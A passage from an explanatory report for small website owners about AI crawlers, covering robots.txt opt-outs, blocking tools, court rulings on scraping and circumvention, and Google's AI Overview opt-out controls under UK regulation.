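Neither test can catch a crawler that hides its identity, because both relied on crawlers giving their own names. A scraper can pose as an ordinary browser or as a well-known crawler. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites earlier research that found only moderate obedience among AI crawlers and attributed some of the violations to scrapers using another crawler's name. A blogger who sees "GPTBot" breaking the rules can check whether the request came from one of the internet addresses that OpenAI publishes. The results support only the narrow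 conclusion that the best-known companies' training crawlers usually stay out when a site refuses them by name.

### Where a signal has legal force

In the European Union, ignoring an opt-out can turn lawful copying into infringement. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive permits text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of content, on works the user can lawfully access. Under Article 4(3), this permission doesn't apply if the copyright holder has expressly reserved the right to mine the work "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for online content. An opt-out doesn't affect the separate exception for research organisations in Article 3.

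Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to maintain a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations. Signatories to the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act also commit to using crawlers that follow robots.txt. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, but Meta refused. The European Commission enforces the Act's requirement, so creators who want compensation still have to rely on copyright law.

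Courts have disagreed about what counts as machine-readable. A photographer, Robert Kneschke, sued LAION, a German nonprofit that had downloaded one of his pictures while building a dataset for AI training. The picture agency's terms of use, written in ordinary prose, banned automated downloading. In 2024 a Hamburg court suggested that this might be enough, because software can now interpret prose. In December 2025 the appeal court held that such a notice was not machine-readable in 2021, when LAION made the copy. A notice in the terms of use might count for copies made today, but a creator would be unwise to rely on it alone.

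A reservation can also fail because it names too few crawlers. Dutch news publishers had refused a handful of AI crawlers, including GPTBot, in their robots.txt files, but had not named the one used by HowardsHome, a news-monitoring service. In October 2024 an Amsterdam court held that they had not reserved their rights against HowardsHome. Neither ruling binds courts in other EU countries, but the Dutch one exposes a weakness in the sample file above. A European creator could strengthen it by adding a line such as `Content-Signal: ai-train=no` under the asterisk, where it addresses every company. Cloudflare's standard wording for these signals cites Article 4.

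Europe has no agreed opt-out format, however. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from the news media standards body IPTC, counts at least ten technical ways to refuse training and warns that they aren't always consistent. IPTC's own guidance of March 2026 recommends thirteen techniques, which is a lot for someone who runs a site alone to implement.

American law has no equivalent of Article 4(3). Whether a company may train on a page without permission depends mainly on fair use, which doesn't require a creator to opt out first. The publisher Ziff Davis argued in its lawsuit against OpenAI that ignoring robots.txt amounted to breaking through a technical lock, which US copyright law prohibits. A federal judge in New York dismissed that claim in late 2025, comparing the file to a "keep off the grass" sign.

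In the United Kingdom, the exception for text and data mining covers only non-commercial research, so a company that copies pages there for commercial training can't use it, whether or not the creator has set a signal. In December 2024 the government proposed a wider exception with an opt-out similar to the EU's. Many creators opposed the proposal because it would have made them responsible for refusing.

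### Copies beyond the creator's reach

A robots.txt file applies only to the site it sits on. If someone saves a blogger's recipe to Pinterest, quotes it in a forum or rewords it on another site, the owner of that site decides which crawlers to admit. OpenAI acknowledged this in a position paper for an IETF workshop, calling robots.txt "an incomplete solution" because many creators don't control the websites where their work appears.

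In May 2024 OpenAI announced Media Manager, a tool meant to recognise a creator's work wherever it appeared and apply their wishes to it. OpenAI had not released it by January 2025, and a former employee told TechCrunch "I don't think it was a priority", according to *OpenAI Failed to Deliver Opt-out Tool* (2025).

A change to robots.txt also takes time to work and doesn't remove copies that crawlers have already made. OpenAI says its search systems take about 24 hours to adjust, and blocking CCBot leaves Common Crawl's existing archives as they are. If a site has fifteen years of recipes and few new posts, most of its work may already be in those older copies. A news site or a blog that tests products every week has more to gain from blocking crawlers, because much of its future income will come from work it hasn't written yet.

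## Shutting AI crawlers out

When a crawler ignores robots.txt, the server sends it the page as it would to any other visitor. With a barrier in place, the server refuses the request, usually with the error code 403 ("forbidden"), or makes the visitor pass a test first. A barrier doesn't depend on the cooperation of the crawler's operator, but the server has to tell crawlers from readers, and it sometimes gets this wrong.

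### How a server recognises a crawler

The simplest check uses the user-agent string, a short piece of text in each request that identifies the visiting program. A server can refuse every request whose string contains "GPTBot" or "Bytespider". In Liu and colleagues' test, Bytespider fetched pages despite robots.txt. This check would block it as long as it uses its own name, but wouldn't block a crawler that sends a browser's user-agent string.

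A server can also check the internet address a request comes from, for example against OpenAI's published list of crawler addresses. It can flag a request labelled as coming from a browser if it comes from a data centre, since most readers connect from a home or a phone. However, a strict rule would also block some readers who use privacy services that run in data centres.

A visitor's behaviour can also help identify a crawler. A program can request hundreds of pages in a minute, while a reader might open two. Security software can run a short test in the visitor's browser or show a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Google protects its results pages this way with a system called SearchGuard, according to Internet Cases. Cloudflare also assesses how visitors move the cursor. These checks can catch crawlers that hide their identity, but a reader who fails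 one may leave.

Cryptographic signatures can verify who operates a bot. The operator signs each request with a secret key, and the server checks the signature against a public key that the operator has published. Nobody else can produce a valid signature, so other bots cannot impersonate it. But signatures identify only bots whose operators want to be recognised.

### What a small site can use

Cloudflare's network sits in front of more than 20% of the web. Once an owner connects a domain, Cloudflare receives requests before the site's host does and can refuse them. The AI controls come at no extra cost on every plan, including the free one. Lee and Becker, in *Your site, your rules*, divide AI bots into three categories that an owner can control separately: "Search" for building an index, "Agent" for acting on a person's behalf, and "Training".

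Cloudflare has changed its defaults for AI crawlers several times. In July 2025 it announced that it would block them by default. A year later, it planned to block Training and Agent bots on the ad-carrying pages of every new domain, but then narrowed that plan. *Say it once* (Lee, 2026) explains that new customers who say their site earns money from ads start with a setting that disallows training. Other new customers start with no blocks and have to choose them.

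*Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Training control has had four settings since 15 September 2026.

| Setting | Training-only crawlers, such as GPTBot | Googlebot, Bingbot and Applebot |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Can enter | Can enter |
| Disallow AI Training | Cannot enter | Can enter for search, but robots.txt asks them not to train |
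| Block on pages with ads | Cannot open those pages | Cannot open those pages |
| Block | Cannot enter | Cannot enter |

An ad-funded creator should avoid the last two settings. Before that date, Block did not affect Googlebot, so following older instructions for using it can now put a site's Google traffic at risk. For a site that makes $2,500 a month and gets 70% of its visits from Google, that would put $1,750 a month at risk. *Report That Cloudflare AI Bot Blocking Prevents Googlebot From Indexing Sites* (Montti, 2026) described a complaint of this kind in August, before the change. The complaint was only anecdotal, but checking Google's crawl reports after changing any blocking setting takes a few minutes.

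For the three search crawlers, "Disallow AI Training" is still only a signal. According to Southern's *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* (2026), Google and Apple honour such opt-outs, but Bing's support for the robots.txt rule is pending. Cloudflare says it admits crawlers that combine search and training only if their operators meet four conditions, including showing site owners which of their pages were available for training. PPC Land's *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* (2026) noted in August that no major operator offered such a report. Cloudflare still admitted all three crawlers in September.

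The Agent setting can stop ChatGPT from opening a page when a user asks about it, but none of the Training settings can. Blocking adds the most protection beyond robots.txt for these fetches, because OpenAI says the file may not apply to them. The Search category covers both ordinary search engines and AI search indexes, so an owner who wants to block OpenAI's search crawler but allow Googlebot needs a separate rule.

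Creators who don't want to send their traffic through Cloudflare can block crawlers through their own host. On a self-hosted WordPress site, a security plugin or a few lines in the server's configuration can block them by name or IP address. This costs little, but the owner has to keep the list current, and a mistake can shut out Google or readers. A host's "block AI" button may only add requests to robots.txt, as Squarespace's did, rather than block the crawlers.

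A computational challenge makes the visitor's browser solve a small problem before the page loads. The server sends a random text, and the browser guesses numbers until it finds one that, combined with the text, gives a scrambled code with a required beginning, such as four zeros. Each character of the code has 16 possible values, so four zeros take 16⁴, or 65,536, guesses on average, while the server can check the answer with one calculation. If the challenge takes half a second per page, a reader barely notices, but a crawler loading a million pages uses 139 hours of processor time.

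That much processor time costs only a few dollars to rent, so the challenge deters careless mass crawling better than it deters a rich company. Anubis is a free program that sets such challenges. Site owners have to install it on the server, which most cheap shared hosting doesn't allow, and exempt search crawlers.

Logins and paywalls keep out anyone without an account, provided the server doesn't send the text until the reader signs in. The drawback is a smaller audience, as Cloudflare's Allen writes in *Giving users choice with Cloudflare's new Content Signals Policy*. Someone who wants the baking time for a Christmas cake will probably go to another blog rather than create an account. A login therefore suits a site funded by subscriptions much better than one funded by ads.

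### How much crawling there is, and how much is undeclared

Bots made 57.4% of all requests for web pages on Cloudflare's network in early June 2026, according to PPC Land. On publishers' sites, TollBit counted one AI bot visit for every 31 human visits in late 2025, Digiday reports. Cloudflare's figure includes every kind of bot, and many sites on its network have few human readers. TollBit's figure includes only the AI bots it can identify. Both companies sell tools for controlling bots, but crawling is clearly growing. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) found one AI visitor in every 200 at the start of 2025.

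The mix of AI traffic is also changing. HUMAN Security, cited in Fortune (2026), found that scraper traffic grew 597% in a year. Training crawlers still made up 67.5% of AI-driven traffic, but their share was shrinking.

Most figures on blocking measure how many sites block crawlers, not how many requests they refuse. Rijo reports that 17% of sites on Cloudflare block AI training and under 1% block search. TollBit counted a 336% rise in the number of sites refusing or redirecting AI bots in the year to mid-2025. Popular sites restrict AI crawlers more often than others. *When Search Eats the Web* (2026) cites estimates that about 25% of the thousand most popular sites do so, compared with 10% of the top million.

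AI crawlers have also been ignoring robots.txt more often. TollBit found that 13.26% of AI bot requests ignored the file in the second quarter of 2025, about four times the earlier share. By the fourth quarter the figure was 30%, and ChatGPT was the worst offender, according to Digiday. PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026) gives a lower figure for the first half of 2026, but it covers only Europe and only bots that fetch pages for users, so it doesn't show that compliance improved.

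Sites can block many of these bots quite easily. ChatGPT's page fetcher, for example, identifies itself by name, so a server can refuse it. Undeclared crawlers are harder to block. In 2025 Cloudflare removed the AI answer engine Perplexity from its list of verified bots after documenting crawlers that didn't identify themselves as Perplexity's. No one knows how much crawling is undeclared, because a crawler that successfully passes for a reader is counted as a human visitor.

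### Whether blocking costs visits

*Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) provides the best evidence that blocking AI crawlers has a downside. It covers 30 large news sites, including CNN and The New York Times, from November 2022 to May 2024. In the paper, "blocking" means adding a robots.txt rule against an AI crawler, which keeps the crawler out if it obeys the rule.

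Twenty-four of the sites added such a rule, at different times from mid-2023. The researchers compared the change in each site's weekly visits with the change at sites that had not yet added a rule or never did. In the six weeks after blocking, visits were about 7% lower than expected from this comparison. Estimates of the drop from three sources of traffic data ranged from 6.3% to 7.1%, though only one was clearly different from zero by the usual 95% standard. One source recorded real people's browsing, so the drop was probably not just in bot visits.

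Zhao and Berman also checked other explanations. Traffic at the sites that blocked AI crawlers had not been falling relative to the others before they did so, and 19 of the 24 changed nothing else in robots.txt around that time. When the researchers assigned random blocking dates to the blocking sites, none of 50 attempts produced as large a fall. But after about 20 weeks the estimated loss was no longer distinguishable from zero. Some articles still quote a loss of 23.1% of monthly visits from the same research, but the April 2026 version gives the 7% figure.

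Their explanation is that AI answers mention a blocked newspaper less often, so fewer people think of visiting it. This is hard to believe because most chatbots in 2023 answered from their training data alone, so a blocking rule added that autumn came too late to change their answers. The fall in visits may be real, but its cause is uncertain.

It is also uncertain whether a small site would lose visits. Even the smallest of the 30 had about 448,000 visits a day. In the researchers' analysis of 500 news sites, those ranked 101st to 500th had 1.7% more visits after blocking, with a margin of error from a 9% loss to a 14% gain. That shows no sign of harm, but it doesn't rule out a loss as large as the one at the biggest sites. The sites are also news publishers rather than blogs, and the data end before Google launched AI Overviews.

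A site that makes $2,500 a month would lose $175 a month if its income fell 7%. The loss could be less than $25 a month if blocking only removed visits from chatbots, which supplied less than 1% of page views at the publishers Chartbeat tracks. A recipe blog's loss would probably be closer to the lower figure, because few people visit one after seeing its name in a chatbot's answer.

Blocking is unlikely to bring back many of the visits that AI answers replaced. If one blogger blocks AI crawlers, the services still have thousands of other Christmas cake recipes. *When Search Eats the Web* cites research in which opt-outs weakened AI systems' knowledge of specialised fields when major publishers refused, but not their general knowledge. A site such as All About Berlin, which has data that others don't, would therefore leave a bigger gap by blocking than most food blogs would.

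Blocking can reduce server costs, a benefit that Zhao and Berman list but don't measure. Most small sites pay their host a flat monthly fee, so they save nothing unless crawling slows the site or forces the owner onto a more expensive plan. If crawling raises the bill from $30 to $80 a month, blocking saves $50, twice the most that the example site would lose in chatbot visits. Crawlers can burden a server more than the same number of human visitors would, because hosts keep ready-made copies of popular pages, but crawlers also request old pages that few people read, which the server has to build afresh.

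### When getting past a barrier breaks US law

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law from 1998, prohibits circumventing a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. It also bans selling tools for that purpose. A court can award $200 to $2,500 for each violation. A Section 1201 claim is separate from a copyright infringement claim, though US appeal courts disagree about whether the owner must also show a connection to infringement.

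In *Ziff Davis v. OpenAI*, the court held that robots.txt is not a measure that controls access under section 1201. A measure controls access if a visitor has to apply something to get in, such as a password, but a crawler needs nothing to open a page covered by robots.txt, according to the ruling of 15 December 2025, quoted on Eric Goldman's blog. The court also held that ignoring the file is not circumvention. Ziff Davis then tried to add allegations about industry practice and OpenAI's own understanding of robots.txt, but Stein (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, refused permission. The section 1201 claim therefore stayed out of the lawsuit, though the 2025 ruling dismissed only part of the case.

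Two other cases concern a real barrier, Google's SearchGuard. In December 2025, Google sued SerpApi, which sells data it collects from Google's results pages. A federal judge in California dismissed every claim on 20 July 2026, according to PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* (2026). Search Engine Journal's *Court Dismisses Google's DMCA Claims Against SerpApi* reports that the judge held that the DMCA does not protect keeping scrapers away from results with no copyrighted content. Google could try again over copyrighted images in its Knowledge Panels, the fact boxes beside some results. It filed an amended complaint, and SerpApi (2026) asked the court to dismiss that too. A hearing was scheduled for 29 September, but no further steps had been reported as of December 2026.

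Reddit has done better so far. It alleges that SerpApi sold a tool to get past SearchGuard and that Perplexity paid to use it to collect Reddit posts from Google's results. On 31 July 2026, a federal judge in New York let the main section 1201 claims proceed and found that SearchGuard controls access, according to MLex's *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI* (2026). The judge dismissed a claim under section 1201(b), which covers measures that restrict copying and other uses. As Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) explains, SearchGuard limits who can reach the content but not what they do with it afterwards.

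The two judges reached different results partly because of Reddit's contract with Google. The contract names specific prohibited uses, while Google had asserted only in general terms that it held licences, according to Shopifreaks' *Reddit's DMCA case against SerpApi and Perplexity survives dismissal* (2026). Reddit's surviving claims were still pending at the last report. Surviving dismissal doesn't prove them, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the alleged facts are true.

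A creator who uses a login or CAPTCHA should have a better chance under section 1201 than one who relies on robots.txt, because a visitor has to do something to get past the barrier. The creator also owns the copyright in the articles behind it, which avoids the main weakness in Google's case. It is less clear whether refusing crawlers by name would be enough. Most bloggers couldn't use Reddit's argument about text scraped from Google's results, because they have no licensing contract with Google. To sue, a creator first has to find out who got past the barrier, which is hardest when the crawler was undeclared.

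## Refusing Google's AI answers without leaving Google Search

A creator can block OpenAI's crawlers without losing any Google listings. Google's AI answers were harder to refuse because they draw on the pages that Googlebot collects for Search. Until 2026, a blogger who wanted to keep a Christmas cake recipe out of those answers also had to give up something in the ordinary search results.

The `noindex` tag kept the recipe out of AI answers by removing the page from Search altogether. The milder `nosnippet` tag kept the page's text out of both AI answers and ordinary search results. The recipe was still listed, but as a title without a description, next to competitors' listings that had one. Neither tag was very practical for a site that depends on search visits.

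Publishers have challenged this bundling of search with AI under competition law. They have lost so far in the United States, but regulators in Britain and Turkey have ordered Google to let sites refuse its AI answers and still appear in its search results.

### The competition argument and Google's answers

The argument is that Google dominates search, websites can't do without it, Google lets them appear in Search only if they also supply content to its AI, and this harms competition.

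Courts and regulators have largely accepted that Google dominates search. US judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, and in October 2025 the CMA gave the company "strategic market status", which lets the regulator impose rules on it. Google is still contesting the US ruling. According to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, Google and the Justice Department have both appealed and asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026.

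The evidence that websites can't do without Google is stronger for some sites than for others. In the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion*, Mehta summarised the allegations of two small newspaper companies, Helena World Chronicle in Arkansas and Emmerich Newspapers in Mississippi. They said Google supplied 95% of publishers' search traffic. Emmerich's next-largest source of search traffic, DuckDuckGo, supplied 0.17%. But more of the Helena paper's readers came directly to its site than through Google. Google also told Britain's CMA that the regulator had overestimated how much of news publishers' traffic comes from Google. That objection is fair for a newspaper with regular readers, but it doesn't apply well to a travel blog that gets three-quarters of its visits from search.

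Google has given several answers to the claim that it makes sites accept AI use of their content as a condition of appearing in Search. In court it said it had no agreement with the publishers. It also described its conduct as a lawful "refusal to deal" on Penske Media's preferred terms, according to Law360's *PENSKE MEDIA CORPORATION et al v. GOOGLE LLC et al*. This is a serious defence, because US courts rarely force even a monopolist to do business on terms that suit the other side. Google also told the CMA that Search is an integrated product whose features can't be separated, which would mean that it wasn't forcing a second product on anyone. That description of the technology is less convincing now that Google offers a setting that leaves a site out of AI answers while still listing it, though the setting doesn't settle whether the law treats them as two products.

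Publishers say Google harms competition by taking their work without payment and using it to compete with them for readers and advertising. Google replies that AI Overviews make people use Search more, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Agarwal and Sen's experiment offers little evidence that websites benefit too, since Overviews cut organic clicks by 39.8%.

To win an antitrust case in the United States, though, a private plaintiff has to show more than lost visits. It has to show "antitrust injury", meaning harm that comes from weakened competition. A baker who loses customers to a better bakery next door, for example, has no antitrust claim. Google can argue that an Overview is likewise just a better product. Publishers reply that Google makes Overviews from their work, and that they can't withhold it without leaving Google Search.

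### Why the American suits failed

The two newspaper companies wanted to represent every US publisher of written digital news that Google had indexed since November 2019. Mehta dismissed their case in the US District Court for the District of Columbia in March 2026, partly because they were not the right parties to bring it. A plaintiff must have been injured in the market where competition is restrained, and for their main claims that market was general search. The companies argued that they supplied content for Google's index or, alternatively, that they bought search traffic. Mehta rejected both theories.

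Their tying claim also failed, because Mehta saw the arrangement as an exchange of content for traffic, not a forced purchase. According to Press Gazette, Google also persuaded the judge that Search and AI Overviews are not separate products. He thought Gemini would have been a better candidate for the second product, but still not a plausible one.

The Courier-Herald's *Publishers lose Google case, for now* quotes Bagley, an owner of the Helena paper, who was surprised to lose after the government had already won its monopoly case. The two results are compatible because a newspaper has to show that Google injured it, while the Justice Department sues on the public's behalf and doesn't have to show an injury to itself.

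Chegg and Penske relied mainly on a different theory, reciprocal dealing, in which a company uses its power as a seller to make its customers supply it with something in return. This seemed closer to Mehta's own description of the exchange, but on 30 September 2026 the judge dismissed both suits because reciprocal dealing requires an agreement. The companies had shown only that they expected visitors in return for free content, and Mehta wrote that "an expectation is not an agreement" (Rao, 2026, *Are AI Overviews killing websites?*).

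Without a contract, creators also have no agreement to challenge in court. Judge Mehta didn't accept that a site and a search engine agree by their conduct when the site admits Googlebot year after year and the search engine lists it. Bryant (2026), in *Penske Media Lawsuit Over Google's AI Search Summaries Dismissed*, quotes his view that sending traffic "is simply how a general search engine works".

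Mehta was deciding whether the companies had described a breach of antitrust law, and did not find that Overviews are harmless. According to Rao, he expressed some sympathy for publishers but thought Congress or regulators were better suited to handle the matter. PYMNTS's *US Judge Dismisses Publisher Antitrust Cases Against Google Over AI Search* (2026) describes the ruling as rejecting these particular legal theories without settling whether publishers should be paid. An appeal court could disagree. For now, this argument has failed at the first stage even for the owner of Rolling Stone, so a food blogger has no reason to pay a lawyer to try it.

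### The European and Turkish cases

European law offers publishers a more promising route because it can forbid a dominant company from imposing unfair terms, even without a negotiated agreement. In 2025 the Independent Publishers Alliance complained to the European Commission that publishers could not keep their work out of AI Overviews without losing their place in search results.

The Commission opened a formal investigation in December 2025 into whether Google uses publishers' content for AI on unfair terms. The investigation was still pending in June 2026, when the CMA listed it among the foreign developments it was following. These investigations have no legal deadline. If the Commission finds against Google, it can fine the company and order it to change its conduct, but it doesn't award damages to the sites that complained.

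Turkey has moved faster, with its competition authority issuing an interim order on 8 October 2026 that requires Google to let news sites leave AI Overviews and AI Mode while staying in Search. Rijo (2026) reports in *Turkey forces Google to let news sites exit AI Overviews* that news publishers also won protection from discrimination and terms that reflect the value of their work. The order is for news publishers, so a recipe or travel blog can't count on it.

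### What Britain requires of Google

The British rules are wider. On 3 June 2026 the CMA imposed duties on Google that protect every "publisher", which it defines as anyone who makes content available on the web. That includes individual bloggers. The duties apply to what Google shows people in the United Kingdom, so an American blogger has the same rights as a British newspaper over AI answers shown there.

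The CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) lists the main duties. The table adds the ban on penalties and some of the limits the CMA accepted.

| Google's duty | What a creator gets | What the CMA did not require |
|---|---|---|
| Control over grounding | A way to keep directories, and later single pages, out of AI Overviews and AI Mode | A separate choice for each of the two features |
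| Control over training, including fine-tuning | A way to keep pages out of future training, for models inside and outside Search | Removing pages that a model has already learned from |
| No penalty | The same ranking and display in ordinary results as before | An independent audit at the start |
| Attribution | Clear, accurate credit with a clear way to reach the page | A dedicated procedure for complaints |
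| Data | Impressions, clicks and click-through rate in AI features | Separate figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode |

Publishers worried that Google might punish them abroad for using the controls in Britain, and the CMA added a provision against that. It also barred Google from getting around a refusal, for example by paying someone else to crawl the site. But Google may still use open datasets that anyone can download, so a recipe already in one can reach Google's models even after the blogger has opted out.

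Creators need two settings to refuse both training and grounding for Google's AI search answers. Google told the CMA that pages withheld through Google-Extended would also stay out of fine-tuning for the models that write these answers, so it did not expect to build another control for training. To refuse grounding in Search, creators need the separate control in Search Console.

Google objected that separate choices over training and grounding outside Search would let sites free-ride, staying in AI answers for the traffic while refusing the training that makes those answers possible. Many creators would consider that fair, since normally only grounding gives them a link. The CMA did not require separate choices, because it had seen no evidence that it needed them to achieve its aims.

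Google also opposed page-by-page controls. It said they would require it to crawl pages repeatedly, which would burden both Google and publishers. The CMA found no evidence for the extra crawling and noted that Google already offers similar controls for other purposes. Page-by-page control matters to creators because it would let a blogger withhold a page on how long to boil an egg from AI answers while leaving in a long review.

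Google only has to take reasonable steps to credit sources, and it may consider design and user experience when deciding how to show a link. The CMA dropped an earlier idea of requiring credit for pages that made a "significant contribution" to an answer, because nobody could reliably identify those pages. It also dropped a proposal to make Google publish accuracy figures. A blogger whose name appears above a garbled recipe can report it or withdraw the recipe, but has no dedicated procedure for demanding a correction.

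### Why the CMA did not order a second crawler

Many publishers, along with Cloudflare, wanted the CMA to make Google use separate crawlers for Search and AI. A site could then refuse the AI crawler by name, as it can refuse GPTBot, and check its server logs to see how often Google crawled it for each purpose. They thought this would be easier to trust than a setting on Google's own website. The Association of Online Publishers pointed out that OpenAI and Microsoft already run separate crawlers.

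The CMA agreed that two crawlers could work about as well as better controls, but decided they would cost more. Googlebot made about half of all web crawls in May 2025, while Google's image crawler made 3.3% and its other crawlers 4.3%. A second crawler covering the whole web would therefore be a much bigger undertaking than the extra crawlers Google runs now. The Guardian's owner and DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, said a second crawler would not noticeably burden their servers or harm users. The CMA replied that even a small cost per site becomes large across all the sites in Google's index.

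The regulator's better argument is that even if a blogger blocked a separate AI crawler at the server, Google would still hold a copy of every page on the blog for Search. Someone would still have to check that Google didn't pass that copy to its AI systems. Separate crawlers would have given creators more information, but creators would still have had to trust Google, or the regulator watching it.

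### The December deadline and the Search Console control

Google had until 3 December 2026 to comply with most of the requirement, and has until 3 March 2027 to offer control over single pages. *The publisher conduct requirement*, the CMA's summary for publishers, said Google was already rolling out some of the controls and some of the data. As of 5 December, it was not clear whether Google had delivered the rest. Google will send the CMA a compliance report every six months for the first year, with figures on how many publishers use each control. The CMA expects Google to publish a summary or a non-confidential version.

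The most useful change for creators came before the deadline, when Google made a Search Console setting for leaving its AI search features available worldwide in August 2026. Google had announced in March, while the CMA was still consulting, that it was working on such an option. Stan (2026), in *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers*, reported in June that the company would extend the controls worldwide. Creators outside the UK can use the setting, but they depend on Google choosing to offer it, because the CMA's rules protect only what people in the UK see.

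The control stops Google from using a site's pages to write AI Overviews and AI Mode answers, and removes the site's links from them. Rijo describes it as a single switch, so a creator can't stay in one feature and leave the other. The site keeps its ordinary listings, but Google can still show an Overview above them, written from other people's pages. If a rewriting site has reworded the Christmas cake recipe, Google can probably still use the copy.

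To decide whether to use the switch, a creator needs to know how many visits the AI features send. Dobler (2026), in *Google muss ab 3. Dezember Klicks aus AI Overviews in Großbritannien ausweisen*, advises site owners to check what share of their Search Console traffic is British, because Google's duty to report these clicks covers only users there. The CMA also wants Google to label visits that come from an AI feature. Owners could then use their own traffic software to see whether those readers stay, open a second page or buy something, and so test Google's claim about "higher-quality clicks" on their own sites.

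Google resisted providing separate figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode, saying that people move between the two and the numbers would fluctuate. The combined figure is enough for deciding whether to opt out, because the switch turns both off together.

Search Console data can't show how many visits a creator loses to AI Overviews. If 50 people click a link in an Overview and 400 others read the Overview and close the page, Search Console can count the 50 but not the 400. Publishers asked for figures comparing traffic from AI features with traffic from traditional search, but the CMA did not add them. A creator can therefore measure the visits they would lose by opting out of AI answers, but has to estimate the visits they might gain.

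### Eight food blogs and one Overview

Opting out of an AI Overview usually won't make it disappear, because Google can write the same answer from other sites. If it did disappear, opting out would pay. A small game-theory model shows how much this matters.

In a hypothetical case, eight food blogs rank about equally well for the same 1,000 searches a month, and Google shows an Overview citing all eight on every search. At the rates in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, these searches produce 370 organic clicks with the Overview, or 620 without it. About 30 of the 370 go to links inside the Overview, leaving about 340 for the ordinary results.

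For simplicity, this example assumes that the eight blogs receive all these clicks and share them equally. A blog that leaves the Overview keeps its ordinary clicks, and the remaining blogs divide the 30 clicks on the Overview's links. The Overview disappears only when Google has no blog left to cite.

| What the blogs do | Visits to a blog that leaves | Visits to a blog that stays |
|---|---|---|
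| All eight stay | | 46.3 |
| One leaves | 42.5 | 46.8 |
| Four leave | 42.5 | 50.0 |
| Seven leave | 42.5 | 72.5 |
| All eight leave | 77.5 | |

If all eight blogs leave Google's AI answers, each gets 68% more visits. But a blog that leaves alone loses 8%, and the others gain a little. Staying becomes more attractive as more blogs leave, until only one remains. That last blog also does better to leave, since it gets 77.5 visits by leaving and 72.5 by staying.

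Game theorists call this a coordination game with two equilibria, outcomes in which nobody can do better by changing course alone. The bloggers are stuck in the worse one, in which everyone stays. They could move to the better one, in which everyone leaves, if each trusted the other seven to leave.

That good outcome depends on few people clicking the links in an Overview. If those links drew more than 35 clicks per 1,000 searches instead of 30, the last blog would do better by staying in the Overview. Every blogger would then have a reason to break the agreement, whatever the others did, making the game a prisoner's dilemma. So if Google made its links more prominent, as publishers want, a joint walkout would be harder to sustain.

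The real situation is worse for the bloggers than this game. There are thousands of Christmas cake recipes online, so no blog is ever the last one available to cite. YouTube, the most-cited site in Xu and colleagues' audit, belongs to Google and is unlikely to withhold its content. Even with no page to cite, a model could answer many cooking questions from its training. And if competing publishers agreed to withdraw together, they might themselves break competition law, which often forbids rivals from jointly refusing to supply a customer.

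### What leaving costs and when it might pay

The same figures give a rough estimate of what a site would lose by leaving Overviews. The example site, which loses $348 a month to Overviews, used to get 35,000 visits a month from searches that now show them. It has lost 13,930 of those visits and still gets 21,070. About 8% of the remaining visits, or 1,686 a month, would come through links inside Overviews. At $25 per thousand, those visits are worth $42 a month.

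The owner would therefore risk up to $42 a month for a chance to recover some of the $348. Leaving the Overview breaks even if it makes the Overview disappear on about 11% of the affected searches. At that rate, the site regains 11% of its 13,930 lost visits, which roughly equals the link visits it gives up on the other 89% of searches. A blogger with a cake recipe has almost no chance of making the Overview disappear, though All About Berlin might manage it on some searches.

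The $42 could be too high, because some readers who would have clicked the link in the Overview will find the same site in the ordinary results. It could also be too low for a site that Google cites but ranks poorly, because that site gets hardly any ordinary clicks and would lose nearly all its visits from those searches.

Some creators may want to opt out of Google's AI answers even if they lose a little income. Opting out would at least stop Google from using Inspired Taste's pages in "Frankenstein recipes", and a blogger might accept losing $42 a month to protect their reputation.

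The CMA expects the controls to strengthen publishers' bargaining position with Google, but one small site's exit puts very little pressure on the company. Several publishers told the CMA that they would feel unable to leave because Overviews are so prominent on the page. In discussing training, the regulator reasoned that withdrawals would do little harm to Google's AI, partly because Google's index is so large. A newspaper group with thousands of exclusive stories has more leverage, and PYMNTS reports that Google is already paying roughly 100 publishers in a pilot.

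Under the CMA's rule, every publisher gets the same controls, so a site that opts out of AI answers won't lose traffic to rivals that aren't allowed to opt out. It can still lose traffic to rivals that choose to stay, which are the ones that gain in the game above. The CMA has said that it will bring forward work on a fair exchange of value if the controls aren't enough. For small sites, payment terms set by a regulator would solve the coordination problem more directly than an opt-out, because no one would have to leave first.

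No one has yet measured well how opting out affects a site's traffic, so these figures are only estimates. A creator who can set the control for a single directory could run a test. The blogger might withdraw one group of recipes, leave in another with similar seasonal demand, and compare over several months how search visits to each group change from the same weeks of the previous year. Cakes and bread would be a poor pairing, because Christmas would distort the visits to cake recipes. If visits to the withdrawn pages fall by about as many as the AI features used to send, opting out has not brought any readers back, and the blogger can opt those pages back in.

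## Whether the copying infringes copyright

Opt-outs and barriers work only on copies that a company hasn't made yet. AI companies already hold years of web pages, so a creator may want to know whether they broke copyright law by copying them. To win, the creator needs three things to be true:

1. The page contains expression that copyright protects.
2. The company copied that expression.
3. No defence excuses the copying.

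In the United States, the main defence is fair use, which permits some copying without permission. Whether it covers AI training was still unsettled on 5 November 2026, according to Williams's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

### What copyright protects on a web page

Copyright protects how an author expresses something, but anyone can use the facts, ideas and methods in it. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the US Supreme Court let a publisher copy names and numbers from a telephone company's directory, ruling that the work of collecting facts does not earn copyright protection. A text needs only a little creativity to qualify for copyright.

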